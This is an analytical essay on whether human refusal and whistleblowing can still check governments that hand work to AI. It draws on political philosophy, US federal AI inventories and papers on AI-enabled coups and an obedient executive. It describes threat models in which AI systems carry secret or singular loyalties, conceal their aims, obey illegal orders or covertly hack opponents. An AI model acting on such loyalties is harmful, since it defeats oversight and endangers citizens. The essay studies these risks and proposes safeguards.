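# Whether Refusal and Whistleblowing Still Check the State When AI Does Its Work

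## How refusal and reporting check a state, and what automation changes

A government acts through people such as the soldiers who carry its weapons, the analysts who read its intelligence and the clerks who pay or stop its pensions, and any of them may balk at an order. *Refusal* means declining to carry out an order or instruction because it is unlawful or gravely wrong. *Whistleblowing* means disclosing wrongdoing learned of through one's work to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it. Courts, elections and legislatures are better-known checks on a state, but they depend on refusal and whistleblowing, since judges and legislators can act only on abuses that come to light. Governments have begun to give some of their employees' work to software, including artificial intelligence (AI). Software carries out its instructions unless someone has designed it not to, and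 people disagree about how far refusal and whistleblowing can still check a state that uses it.

### Why rulers depend on many people

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume was surprised by how easily the few govern the many. The governed always have force on their side, he reasoned, so rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. By opinion he meant the beliefs that a government serves the general advantage, that it has a right to its power, and that owners have a right to their property. He considered fear and the hope of reward secondary. A tyrant's own strength can threaten only a few people, so he can frighten a nation only if people believe that others will act for him.

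Hume wrote that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome could drive his harmless subjects like beasts, but had to lead his Mamluks or his Praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion". A despot therefore depends on persuading the armed men who do his work, and Hannah Arendt thought only robot soldiers could end that dependence.

Two centuries before Hume, Étienne de La Boétie made a similar point as a call to action in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. He argued that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own, and borrows from his subjects the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed", he wrote, and the tyrant will fall without being attacked, like a colossus without its pedestal.

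Later in the same work he explained why this seldom happens. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand more hold provinces or manage finances under the six hundred. Millions more are tied to the tyrant through them. Each has something to lose, so a subject who thinks of withdrawing his obedience faces neighbours who make their living by obeying. Rulers also use deliberate measures, known as *coup-proofing*, to make the armed forces or officials unable or unwilling to remove them, such as choosing staff for loyalty. La Boétie gave a reason for such measures when he wrote that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards.

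### The four steps

To check an abuse, an official has to see it, judge it to be wrong, refuse to take part, and tell someone who can respond. Refusing and reporting can happen separately, since a clerk may carry out an order and then report it, or refuse it and tell no one.

In a hypothetical case, a minister gives the benefits office a list of 6,000 of his political opponents and orders it to stop their payments. The office's sixty clerks each receive a hundred files.

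How much a clerk can learn about a list of claimants depends on how the office divides the work. If she saw only one file, and the claimant's circumstances had not changed, she would suspect a typing error. After a hundred such files she may recognise an opposition councillor's name, and once colleagues mention over lunch that they have found others, she can guess that the list targets the opposition.

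She then has to judge the order. The rules let her stop a payment when a claimant finds work or dies, and they contain nothing about politics. A *manifestly unlawful order* is one whose illegality would be obvious to an ordinary person in the recipient's position. If the minister gives his reason in the letter, this order is manifestly unlawful. If he writes only of an "eligibility review", she has only a suspicion. She also has some *discretion*, meaning room to decide how, or whether, a rule applies to a case, and she could use it to find that each claimant still qualifies. Scholars call public services in which front-line staff use such discretion to decide individual cases *street-level bureaucracy*.

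If she declines, her supervisor divides her hundred files among the other fifty-nine clerks, who get fewer than two extra each, and the payments still stop on schedule. If forty clerks decline, the remaining twenty have three hundred files each, and the minister must wait, threaten the clerks, hire more, or explain himself.

Reporting does not depend in this way on how many people take part. One clerk can take a copy of the list to an ombudsman, a judge or a newspaper, and the copy is no less damaging if all her colleagues obey. But she needs a recipient with the power and the will to respond.

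*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists reasons American federal staff might refuse an illegal order. The law protects them from punishment at work if they refuse to break it, a later president's prosecutors may charge them if they comply, and they bring their own moral and political commitments to the job. But they also have incentives to comply, because they depend on a salary and answer to a supervisor.

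### Resignation, slow-walking and leaking

Officials can also obstruct an order in ways that are easily confused with refusal and whistleblowing. *Resignation* ends the official's part in the wrong but leaves the post open for someone more willing. *Slow-walking* means appearing to obey while deliberately delaying the work. A clerk might ask for written confirmation, send files back for a missing date, and process only two names on the list each day. This is safer than open refusal because she can deny it, but that deniability also means it alerts nobody outside the office. *Leaking* means giving information to outsiders without permission, whatever the subject or motive. A clerk who passes the minister's list to a reporter is both leaking and blowing the whistle, while one who passes on the minister's holiday plans is only leaking.

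Refusal, slow-walking and resignation usually stop an order only when many people take part, unless the person refusing is hard to replace quickly, such as the only official with authority to release funds. Whistleblowing and leaking need only one person who has seen enough. If an office is cut from sixty clerks to three, a single refusal removes a third of the labour, but only three people are left who might refuse or report, and a minister can choose three people more carefully than sixty.

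### The same order, given to software

If the minister's office instead uploads the list to the payment system, the software matches the 6,000 names against its records and marks each payment as stopped. The job needs one official to start it and perhaps one engineer to keep the system running.

Nobody opens a file. If the engineer happens to look, she may notice a table of names with no legal ground attached. The claimants notice at once because their money does not arrive, but each knows only his own case and has a letter about an eligibility review. The wrong can still be discovered, but discovery now starts with scattered complaints from outside the office.

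Judgement has also moved to the people who design the software. Conventional software tests the conditions its designers wrote into it. Unless they required a legal ground for every stop, the job runs without one. If they did require one, the job fails until someone enters a ground, true or false. A public service in which software decides cases and its designers hold the discretion is called a *system-level bureaucracy*. Those designers may have made their choices years before the minister drew up his list.

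An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks from instructions in ordinary language, might be able to compare the order with the benefits statute and detect the conflict. Whether it then refuses depends on its design. A *law-following AI* is designed to refuse illegal actions even when its principal, the person it acts for, orders them. An AI system with *singular loyalty* instead obeys one person or a small group in preference to the law or the institution. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that, unless the law requires otherwise, developers will optimise government systems to obey their principals and ultimately the president. They also expect these systems to guard official secrets and therefore never blow the whistle. Legislation or a supplier's own policy could prove this forecast wrong.

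Software usually leaves a trace. An *audit log* is an automatic record of who did what in a computer system and when, and a *query log* is an audit log of searches. In the example, the log would contain the time of the upload, the account that made it and all 6,000 changes, which is better evidence than most clerks could take out of the building. But someone with access must read the log and pass it on before it becomes a report.

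### Three degrees of automation

The example went straight from sixty clerks to none. Most real systems lie somewhere between, and it helps to distinguish three degrees.

In the mildest case, software only advises. It marks the 6,000 files "recommend stop", and a clerk must confirm each one. This arrangement, in which a person must approve a machine's proposed action before it takes effect, is called a *human in the loop*. The clerk can still see what is being done, judge whether it is right, refuse to do it, and report it. But she is vulnerable to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and having a hundred recommendations to review by five o'clock will make it worse.

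At the next degree of automation, software acts unless someone stops it. The system notifies a supervisor that the payments will end on Friday, and they end unless the supervisor objects. A clerk could hold up the old order by doing nothing, but refusal now requires a supervisor to pay attention and deliberately intervene. However, one objection may prevent all 6,000 cutoffs, which no single clerk could have done.

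When software carries out the minister's instruction on its own, nobody decides whether to act in each case. People can still refuse to build or maintain the system, and they can discover afterwards what it did.

Officials can misdescribe how automated their work is. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Scott Kupor (2026), director of the US Office of Personnel Management, told agencies to ask what actually supplies the justification for a decision. An official who reads an applicant's documents and reaches her own conclusion has made the decision, even if software summarised the file for her. If officials approve the software's output without reviewing the record behind it, the output is a principal basis for the decision, even when the process formally includes a review step. Kupor treats a written rationale that only restates the machine's as a warning sign.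 By his test, a benefits clerk who clicks "confirm" a hundred times in an afternoon is only nominally reviewing the decisions.

### How far governments had gone by 2026

The United States publishes an annual inventory of AI uses in its civilian agencies. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) runs the inventory. OMB has also pushed agencies to adopt AI faster, in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The 2025 inventory, published in consolidated form in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact.

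Each entry is a purpose for which an agency uses or plans to use AI, so a pilot for ten people counts the same as a system that affects millions. Sources also disagree about growth. Government Executive gives a rise of 105 per cent, from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69 per cent, which implies a 2024 total of more than 2,100. Some of the rise comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency had changed what it reported without greatly changing what it did.

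Many of the listed systems were not yet in use. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register that a third party rebuilt from OMB's file, counts 1,479 uses in pre-deployment, 440 in pilot, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired, which leaves 338 with no stage accounted for. A Washington Examiner commentary, *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, gives 1,818 as the number deployed or in pilot, which matches the register only if all 338 are included. The safer figure is 1,480, which counts only the uses the register lists as deployed or in pilot. O'Keefe and colleagues judged in May 2026 that AI had not yet transformed how the executive branch works.

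The inventory leaves out the places where refusal matters most. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and national security systems elsewhere, so the count excludes the software that soldiers and intelligence analysts use. The guidance also lets agencies report common office uses collectively, such as drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code. Those uses are widespread. FedScoop reports that an OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

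The high-impact label is the closest available indication of how many of the 3,611 uses make decisions and how many only advise. It applies when an AI system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with legal or other significant effects on such things as a person's rights, safety or access to services. The previous administration used a wider test, which covered systems that controlled or "significantly influenced" the outcome. Brookings found that 32 uses lost their higher-risk label between the two editions, including nine law-enforcement tools at the Department of Justice. Agencies put another 110 uses in a category for those presumed high-impact but found not to be. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to establish whether a system is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis for one.

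Even an accurate label would not separate the three degrees of automation. The high-impact entries at the Department of Veterans Affairs include a summariser of clinical data, which appears to be advisory, and a network-security tool whose name includes "Automated Enforcement", which suggests that it acts on its output. OMB asks agencies about fail-safes and appeals for high-impact systems in full deployment, but its listed fields don't cover whether a person must approve an output before it takes effect. By Brookings' count, more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lack some of the required information on risk. AI Analytics' register shows an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses, though that total includes systems too early in development for agencies to have to answer the question.

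Suppliers can also limit these uses, unless the contract prevents it. An *any-lawful-use clause* lets a government use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose, regardless of the supplier's own limits. According to Government Executive, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the administration then ordered federal agencies to drop its products, which appear 25 times in the inventory.

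Software can act on citizens without this newer technology. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare payments with tax records from the mid-2010s. If a person did not answer its letters, an automated calculation based on averaged income could produce a debt. The entries in the American inventory closest to the minister's list are advisory. According to FedScoop, two tools at the Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, identify job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. Staff once had to read those documents to find the conflicts, but whoever acts on the results now starts from a list produced by software.

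## The view that automation removes the check

Hume and La Boétie thought a ruler was weak because he needed other people to act for him. Some later writers conclude that if machines could act for him, he would lose that weakness, and no one would be left to refuse his orders or report them. They first applied this reasoning to soldiers, then to civil servants and engineers.

### Robot soldiers

In *Reflections on Violence*, which she expanded into the book *On Violence* (1970), Arendt (1969) distinguished power, people's ability to act together, from violence. She held that power depends on numbers, whereas violence depends on tools. Governments have always had better weapons than their subjects, but she thought this advantage lasts only while soldiers and police are willing to use those weapons. "Where commands are no longer obeyed, the means of violence are of no use", she wrote. In the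 Hungarian Revolution, weapons changed hands within hours. She argued that even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers.

She allowed one exception, for robot soldiers, which she wrote might "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased".

Arendt did not think a man who commanded robot soldiers would have power in her sense, because violence can destroy power but never create it. The robots would let him kill his opponents, but he would still need people to collect taxes and run hospitals. She also cited a forecast that robots would make human soldiers "completely obsolete" within a very few years, but armies still recruit people more than half a century later.

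Roger Berkowitz acknowledged in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) that people must still build, program and maintain the machines. But he argued that programmers and electricians can justify their work far more easily than soldiers and secret agents who arrest and kill dissenters. On his account, some people could still refuse, but they would seldom feel they had to. The engineer in the benefits office is in a similar position because she keeps the payment system running without opening a claimant's file.

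In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that choose and fire on targets without human intervention. It argued that they lack human qualities that act as legal and non-legal checks on the killing of civilians. One non-legal check is a soldier's reluctance to shoot into an unarmed crowd, and a government that expects its troops to hesitate has a motive to replace them. Human Rights Watch also feared that the law would deter less if nobody could be held to account for what the weapons did.

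Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, returned to the argument in a January 2026 essay, writing that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026). He also imagined "a swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones", a phrase that UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* lists among the essay's troubling passages. According to Business Today (2026), he said that soldiers follow orders but can question or refuse unlawful ones, whereas a single leader could in theory control ten million autonomous drones. Replacing ten million soldiers with drones would leave only the people who operate or maintain the drones, or could shut them down, in a position to refuse. Amodei is not a neutral observer, given his company's dispute with the Pentagon over such weapons.

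### The argument about coups

The fullest version of this view is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought. It extends Arendt's exception from soldiers to everyone whose work keeps a ruler in power.

The first premise, like La Boétie's, is that rulers need many people to cooperate. Coup plotters do too, because they have to win over soldiers. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies. According to Forethought, this is because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

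The second premise is that AI will be able to replace these people. The authors mean systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and public administration, together with robots that can do soldiers' and labourers' physical work. They expect competition to push companies and armies to adopt such systems, even if nobody involved is planning a coup.

The third premise is that a developer could build a whole AI workforce to be loyal to one person alone. A leader who relies on human workers has to earn their allegiance and keep earning it.

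If all three premises hold, one person or a small group could seize power without human supporters. They would not need to automate the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. Once in power, the new rulers could use AI to replace striking workers and, eventually, their own allies.

Of the three risk factors Forethought identifies, singular loyalty bears most directly on refusal. Government employees can use their discretion, refuse orders they think are illegitimate, or blow the whistle on them. A head of state could remove that check by replacing these employees with loyal AI. Forethought is especially worried about institutions meant to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

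Another risk factor is *secret loyalty*, in which an AI system appears to serve the institution that uses it but works for someone else. An army might test its robots, find that they follow the law, and learn only during a coup that they obey an executive at the company that developed the AI. The army's officers would have had no reason to refuse to deploy the robots.

The remaining factor is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Few companies can afford to develop leading systems, and their executives or senior officials might keep the best versions for themselves. They could then design weapons or break into military computers without needing employees who might report them. These risks can also compound, because a chief executive whose AI workforce openly obeys him could order it to build secret loyalty into the next generation of systems.

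The authors illustrate singular loyalty with three scenarios:

- **An AI company** builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers argue successfully that these would hurt productivity. The system will therefore carry out harmful orders that break no law, which could include inserting secret loyalties into later systems.
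- **An army** buys robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival grows. The robots' training tells them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. In some circumstances they will carry out his illegal orders.
- **A popular president** orders AI systems for the whole executive branch that put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks. The press protests and officials resign, but he goes ahead and the courts, under pressure from him, allow it.

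Forethought calls these scenarios "worryingly plausible", though they don't show how likely such events are. They suggest that people would have to object while the system is still being designed or introduced, as the engineers in the first scenario and the officials in the third do. Their superiors can overrule or replace them, and when an unlawful order comes later, nobody is left in the old job to refuse it.

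### Obedience and secrecy in the civil service

O'Keefe and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the daily work of the American executive branch, where the danger need not be a coup. To show what could stay hidden if government AI never blows the whistle, they list scandals that they say came to light only because employees or officers spoke up. These include the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq.

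They add that officials who understand this may give their most controversial tasks to AI. A government could then escape much of the whistleblowing check by automating only a small part of its work, the tasks that employees were most likely to expose. Outsiders would also find it harder to make up for the loss. Software can act before a court has time to issue an order, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that it might hack a rival politician without revealing that the government was responsible.

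Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer and one of O'Keefe's co-authors, had earlier described how AI could weaken officials' resistance while they kept their jobs. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025) begins with the theory of the *unitary executive*, which holds that all executive authority belongs to the president and that he must therefore control everyone who uses it. Courts and scholars have argued for two centuries about whether the American constitution requires this. Rozenshtein thinks the main obstacle to such control has been practical, because no president can supervise nearly three million employees. Some delay or quietly resist his directives, and others do not know what he wants.

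An AI system could act as what Rozenshtein calls a "cognitive proxy" for the president. Developers would train it on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts until it could predict his preferences. Agencies would use it to check memos, agendas and recommendations against those preferences. Rozenshtein estimates that even the most policy-minded presidents have had time for only 20 or 30 major issues, leaving the rest to officials. The proxy could produce a presidential opinion on a wetlands permit or the labelling of organic food. The president could review a sample of its answers to keep it accurate.

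Under this arrangement the president's control could grow without his dismissing anyone. A clerk can still refuse, but it becomes harder for her to stall, because she can no longer say that she was unsure what he wanted, and software can compare her work with his predicted wishes every day.

Rozenshtein gives an early example from 2025, when the Trump administration emailed federal employees an offer of deferred resignation. The Department of Government Efficiency, a body the president set up to cut spending, used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify the replies. It later asked employees to describe what they had done that week and used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein argues that the same technology could assess all their messages for loyalty or dissent. But sorting email replies is much simpler than predicting what a president would decide about a permit, and his example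 doesn't show that a proxy could predict such decisions well.

He also describes AI that enforces the law in every case. Agencies now lack the staff to pursue every violation, so they have to choose among them, which gives officials room for mercy and judgement. In his hypothetical example, a system identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and generates an enforcement action for each person, which immigration officers then carry out. An officer could still refuse a particular case, but she would be defying an instruction rather than using her discretion.

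### How much depends on future AI

The premise that rulers need many people to cooperate is a historical claim that doesn't depend on AI. Even if it is true, those people may not have refused often. Forethought calls human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders "a crucial check on power". If soldiers and officials have seldom refused such orders, automation removes less of a check than proponents of this view suppose.

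Replacing them completely would take much more capable AI. In April 2025 Forethought wrote that all three of its risk factors depended on systems far more advanced than those available then, though many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. By late 2026 AI had improved considerably at work done on a computer. Robots that can do all of an infantry soldier's job are still only a forecast, so a coup using a robot army is still distant.

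Governments can cut many staff without automating all of their work. Rozenshtein says that 20 people using Project Maven, a Pentagon video-analysis program, can now do what once took 2,000. If that is right, 1,980 fewer people might notice that a target was a school. But the figure covers only one kind of analysis, and the remaining 20 people can still refuse or blow the whistle.

Rozenshtein says that all five ways he expects AI to strengthen the presidency, including the proxy and complete enforcement, are possible with existing tools or will be within a few years. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise say that many of the dangers they describe need only AI that exists or is in development. But when they imagine AI taking over much of the work of civil servants and service members, they assume agents that can do any computer-based task as well as a human expert. They describe such agents as a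 goal of AI companies. Their warning about losing human refusal as a check therefore depends more on future progress than their warning about surveillance does.

Obedience is easy to build into an AI system. According to Forethought, current military AI systems only follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. The danger comes when a system no longer needs the operator and nobody has given it another way to recognise an unlawful order. Secret loyalty is harder to build. By April 2025, researchers had trained AI systems to conceal their aims, but Forethought judged that this deception was basic and easy to discover, and that a company insider would find it very difficult to add a secret loyalty to a prominent system unnoticed.

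Forethought disagrees with O'Keefe and colleagues about how AI systems will behave by default. Forethought concedes that AI systems "won't be slavishly loyal to institutional leaders by default". It expects pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms, and significant scrutiny of systems in government and the armed forces. O'Keefe and colleagues see "every reason to assume" the opposite unless the law intervenes. Both think rules could change the outcome, which narrows their disagreement to how much restraint to expect before legislators write those rules.

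Forethought still gives reasons why scrutiny might fail. Leaders have an incentive to demand systems that are loyal to them, and they have enough legitimate authority to press for them. Designers may not know what a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when the courts and the president disagree about what is legal. In a war or other emergency, governments may deploy systems before anyone has examined them properly.

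The paper does not treat the loss of the check as inevitable. It recommends dividing command over autonomous weapons and training AI to follow the law, and says countermeasures could reduce the risk of a coup to very low levels. It accepts that a leader seeking power could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that some would survive because a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. The Trump administration's order to federal agencies to drop Anthropic's products points to a weakness in that argument, since a government can look for another supplier if it dislikes the terms.

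## The view that other people, machines and records can take over the check

A government that replaces sixty clerks with software loses sixty people who could have refused, but others may still be able to refuse. According to a second view, other people, machines or records can take over the functions of seeing an abuse, judging it, refusing to take part and reporting it. A burglar alarm, for example, does part of a night watchman's job by detecting a break-in, though someone still has to respond.

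The four steps a clerk carried out can pass to different substitutes. In the benefits office, a log could record the arrival of the minister's list, an auditor could recognise the list as unlawful, an engineer could halt the job, and a legislator could make it public. But each handover adds a point where the check can fail. If the auditor never opens the log, for example, they can't judge the list.

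O'Keefe and colleagues fear that automation will produce an obedient executive, but they also ask whether other people or machines could restrain it. They ask whether government AI could automatically report abuses to Congress or comply with its subpoenas, whether one AI system could audit another without revealing secrets, and whether AI tools could give whistleblowers an untraceable way to reach an inspector general, the official who investigates an agency from within. They leave these questions to future research.

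### Four possible holders

| Candidate | See | Judge | Refuse | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and operators | The system's design, and individual cases if they look | Yes, but often without legal training | Yes, by declining to build, start or maintain the system | Yes |
| The AI system | Whatever it processes | Possibly | Only if its design allows it | Only if it has permission and a channel |
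| The audit log | Records events for others to see | No | No | No, until someone reads it and passes it on |
| The legislature | Only what others disclose | Yes | Yes, by withholding permission or money | Yes, through hearings and published findings |

Engineers and operators most resemble the old clerks, because they can take all four steps. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, argues in *Losing public law values*, a Miller Center extract from her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, that national security AI moves power from government lawyers to engineers. Engineers build values into a system when they decide which outcomes it should prioritise, whether or not they know any law. An engineer may therefore have more influence than any clerk had over what a department does, but be less able to tell when its actions are illegal. Many engineers also work for private suppliers, and Sonia Katyal argues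 in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that this makes legal protection for whistleblowers more necessary.

Some AI agents are built without an engineer. According to *Launch of Agent Designer*, from the Department of War (the Pentagon), all three million people who work for the department can build their own AI assistants with no coding experience. By May 2026, the department had deployed more than 100,000 agents through the same platform, GenAI.mil, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Pentagon deploys 100,000 AI agents, escalating algorithm warfare with China*. The announcement mostly describes paperwork, such as after-action reports and financial analysis. But an officer who can build an agent himself no longer has to explain the job to an engineer who might object.

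An AI system that processes all 6,000 files could detect a pattern that no single clerk would see, but that does not settle whether the system should report it. Slavkovik and van der Torre (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, argue that machine whistleblowing must follow principles rooted in human whistleblowing, and that regulators need a position on what machines may disclose. An audit log can preserve evidence of an abuse but cannot recognise or stop it.

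### The people automated forces still need

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) disputes the assumption that automation leaves armed forces depending on fewer people. Lindsay distinguishes *substitutes*, which replace a job with something cheaper or better, from *complements*, which become more valuable as the substitute spreads. Cars replaced horses but also created work for road builders, mechanics and petrol stations.

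He divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Machine learning automates prediction, which in his sense includes classifying an image or translating a sentence. Judgement means deciding which outcomes are preferable. A forecasting system can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella also depends on how much a person minds getting wet. As prediction becomes cheaper, good data and good judgement become more valuable.

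Reliable data and agreement about aims are both scarce in war. Each war differs from the last, so old data are a poor guide, and the enemy has reason to corrupt new data. Commanders, agencies and allies disagree about what they want. People must therefore keep finding data, adjusting the software and settling disputes. Lindsay cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile defence programme because he thought nobody could make its software reliable. Parnas wrote that the armed forces flew programmers to ships by helicopter to fix software, and that debugging notes covered the walls of trucks in Vietnam. Lindsay concludes that greater use of AI will make armed forces "more reliant on people, not less".

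If Lindsay is right, a ruler with an automated army still needs many people who could refuse to work. But Lindsay was asking how well military AI would work, and needing more workers does not necessarily lead to more refusals. A technician who labels satellite images may never learn which buildings the army bombed. Like the programmers and electricians Berkowitz describes, she can easily justify her work.

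Experience since 2023 only partly supports Lindsay. Rozenshtein's staffing figures for Project Maven come from Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of how an American army corps used the program. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the corps matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance adds that this happened in exercises and that the corps used 20 soldiers, a count that would exclude the supplier's engineers. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the software has since helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. Lindsay's advice that armed forces prepare for disappointment with AI now looks too pessimistic, at least for targeting.

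Lindsay also wrote before AI agents were in wide use, and treated the AI then available as a way to make predictions. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that armed forces will adopt agents over the next few years for work ranging from logistics and maintenance to offensive cyber operations. Lindsay already considered logistics a good candidate for automation, but his argument depends on people continuing to do much of the maintenance. If agents take on that work as well, some of the new jobs he predicted will go to software.

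Advocates of military AI agents still expect to need people, though fewer of them. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, recommend smaller headquarters staffs whose members manage the agents, verify their recommendations and take over if networks fail. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, an AI supplier, and the Pentagon's AI office supported the research. American University (2025) reports that in tests with several AI models, the best arrangement had agents produce options and a commander refine them.

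GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration* supports Lindsay on the importance of data. One official it quotes complains that policy requires separate networks for different classifications and partners, and wants a single network instead. Building that network would take a lot of human work, but once it existed, the department might need fewer people to move information between systems. Those people are among the ones who might notice what the information was for.

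Lindsay's reasoning implies that the argument that AI creates new human work is weakest inside a state's own borders. AI works best where records are plentiful and officials agree on the goal. He names administration, personnel and intelligence analysis as promising areas, and warns that AI is especially suited to censorship, surveillance and internal security in authoritarian societies. A benefits office also has orderly records and fixed rules, so the minister could probably stop his opponents' payments without creating many new jobs.

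### Congressional approval before deployment

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that the executive obtain Congress's approval before deploying AI in the functions most open to abuse. Congress doesn't carry out the president's orders, so it can't refuse them as a clerk can, but it could withhold permission to use AI that would carry them out.

O'Keefe starts from the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. Senators don't vote on every clerk, because it would take up most of their time and one clerk can do only limited harm. But if a single AI system did nearly all of a department's work, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of the department's head. O'Keefe argues that Congress could not settle that design through general rules, because developers make too many choices for legislators to foresee. Even a law-following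 AI could exploit gaps in the law. Legislators could more easily assess a particular system, including its "character", much as they assess a nominee at a hearing.

Congress would first define *protected use cases*, the functions in which abuse would threaten the constitutional order and later remedies would be inadequate. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployment. He imagines a system that combines purchased data, camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications, identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants and decides whether to recommend prosecution. The system might uncover thousands of real offences, but a government could aim it only at its opponents.

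A statute would then ban AI from these functions by default. O'Keefe compares it to the Posse Comitatus Act, which keeps the regular armed forces out of domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly authorises their use. Congress would approve some exceptions in advance, such as narrow AI systems that seem unlikely to displace many civil servants. It would also allow and fund development and testing, since agencies could not otherwise work out what to propose.

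For anything else, the president would have to submit a proposal that describes the AI models and safeguards, gives test results, and specifies who could use the system, for what purposes and with what oversight. It would also list the changes the agency could make later. A security update might not need another vote, but adapting the software to a riskier use would.

After negotiation, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill that authorised only that deployment, so the ban would still cover every other system. The bill would become law if the president signed it or Congress overrode his veto. In risky cases, legislators could set an expiry date, demand frequent reports, or make the approval void if the agency broke any of its conditions.

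Federal employees who wilfully broke the ban, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. The model is the Antideficiency Act, which prohibits officials from spending more than Congress has appropriated. Such penalties could also make refusal easier for engineers, because an engineer who may be unable to tell whether an "eligibility review" is lawful can still find out whether Congress has approved the system she is installing.

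To avoid relying on the executive's account of its own technology, Congress would create what O'Keefe calls the Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO). The majority and minority parties would each have experts there, and they would share some nonpartisan staff. The majority would receive more money, but the minority would have protections. CAIRO would check the quality of outside tests, run some of its own, and employ people with security clearances to examine classified systems.

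O'Keefe acknowledges that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, and that giving it complex technical decisions might cripple the government's capacity to act. But he cannot see how automating the executive could avoid disaster without more aggressive congressional oversight. Such detailed control has precedent, since early Congresses set the number of troops and even their daily rations, and Congress is still closely involved in major defence purchases. Still, he admits that new resources are unlikely to wake Congress "from its current slumber".

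This reply makes a stronger case that Congress should act than that it would. The default ban partly makes up for this, because a deadlocked Congress would approve nothing and the protected work would stay with people. Passing the ban would be harder. When Rozenshtein suggested congressional authorisation for high-capability AI in October 2025, he pointed out that a president can veto limits on his own power and that a veto-proof majority is very hard to imagine. A president could also read the statute narrowly or use classification to hide his systems from oversight. A Congress controlled by his own party might approve whatever he proposed.

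The proposal would probably not stop the minister's list either. Benefit payments are not among O'Keefe's suggested protected uses, and he would exempt many agencies' work. He has good reason for protecting only a few uses, because Congress could hardly debate each of the 3,611 in the federal inventory. Even for a protected use, Congress would approve the system before knowing what orders officials would give it, so it would still need someone to report an unlawful one.

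### What a new holder needs

Anyone or anything that takes over the check must know what the government is doing, have a motive to object, be independent of the people giving the orders, and have someone to tell.

People can have access to a system without understanding it. Deeks writes that Congress has persistently struggled to understand complex technology, even when its committees gain access to secret programmes. Officials can also misunderstand their own tools. In a case that did not involve AI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and misinformed the court that oversees such surveillance.

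AI may also change what Congress learns from official reports. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. DefenseScoop (2026) describes another official telling a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil for a report so that Congress would still get it. Congress may therefore receive more of the reports it requests. But a person who spends 200 hours working through the papers may discover something that the final report omits, and could tell a legislator about it.

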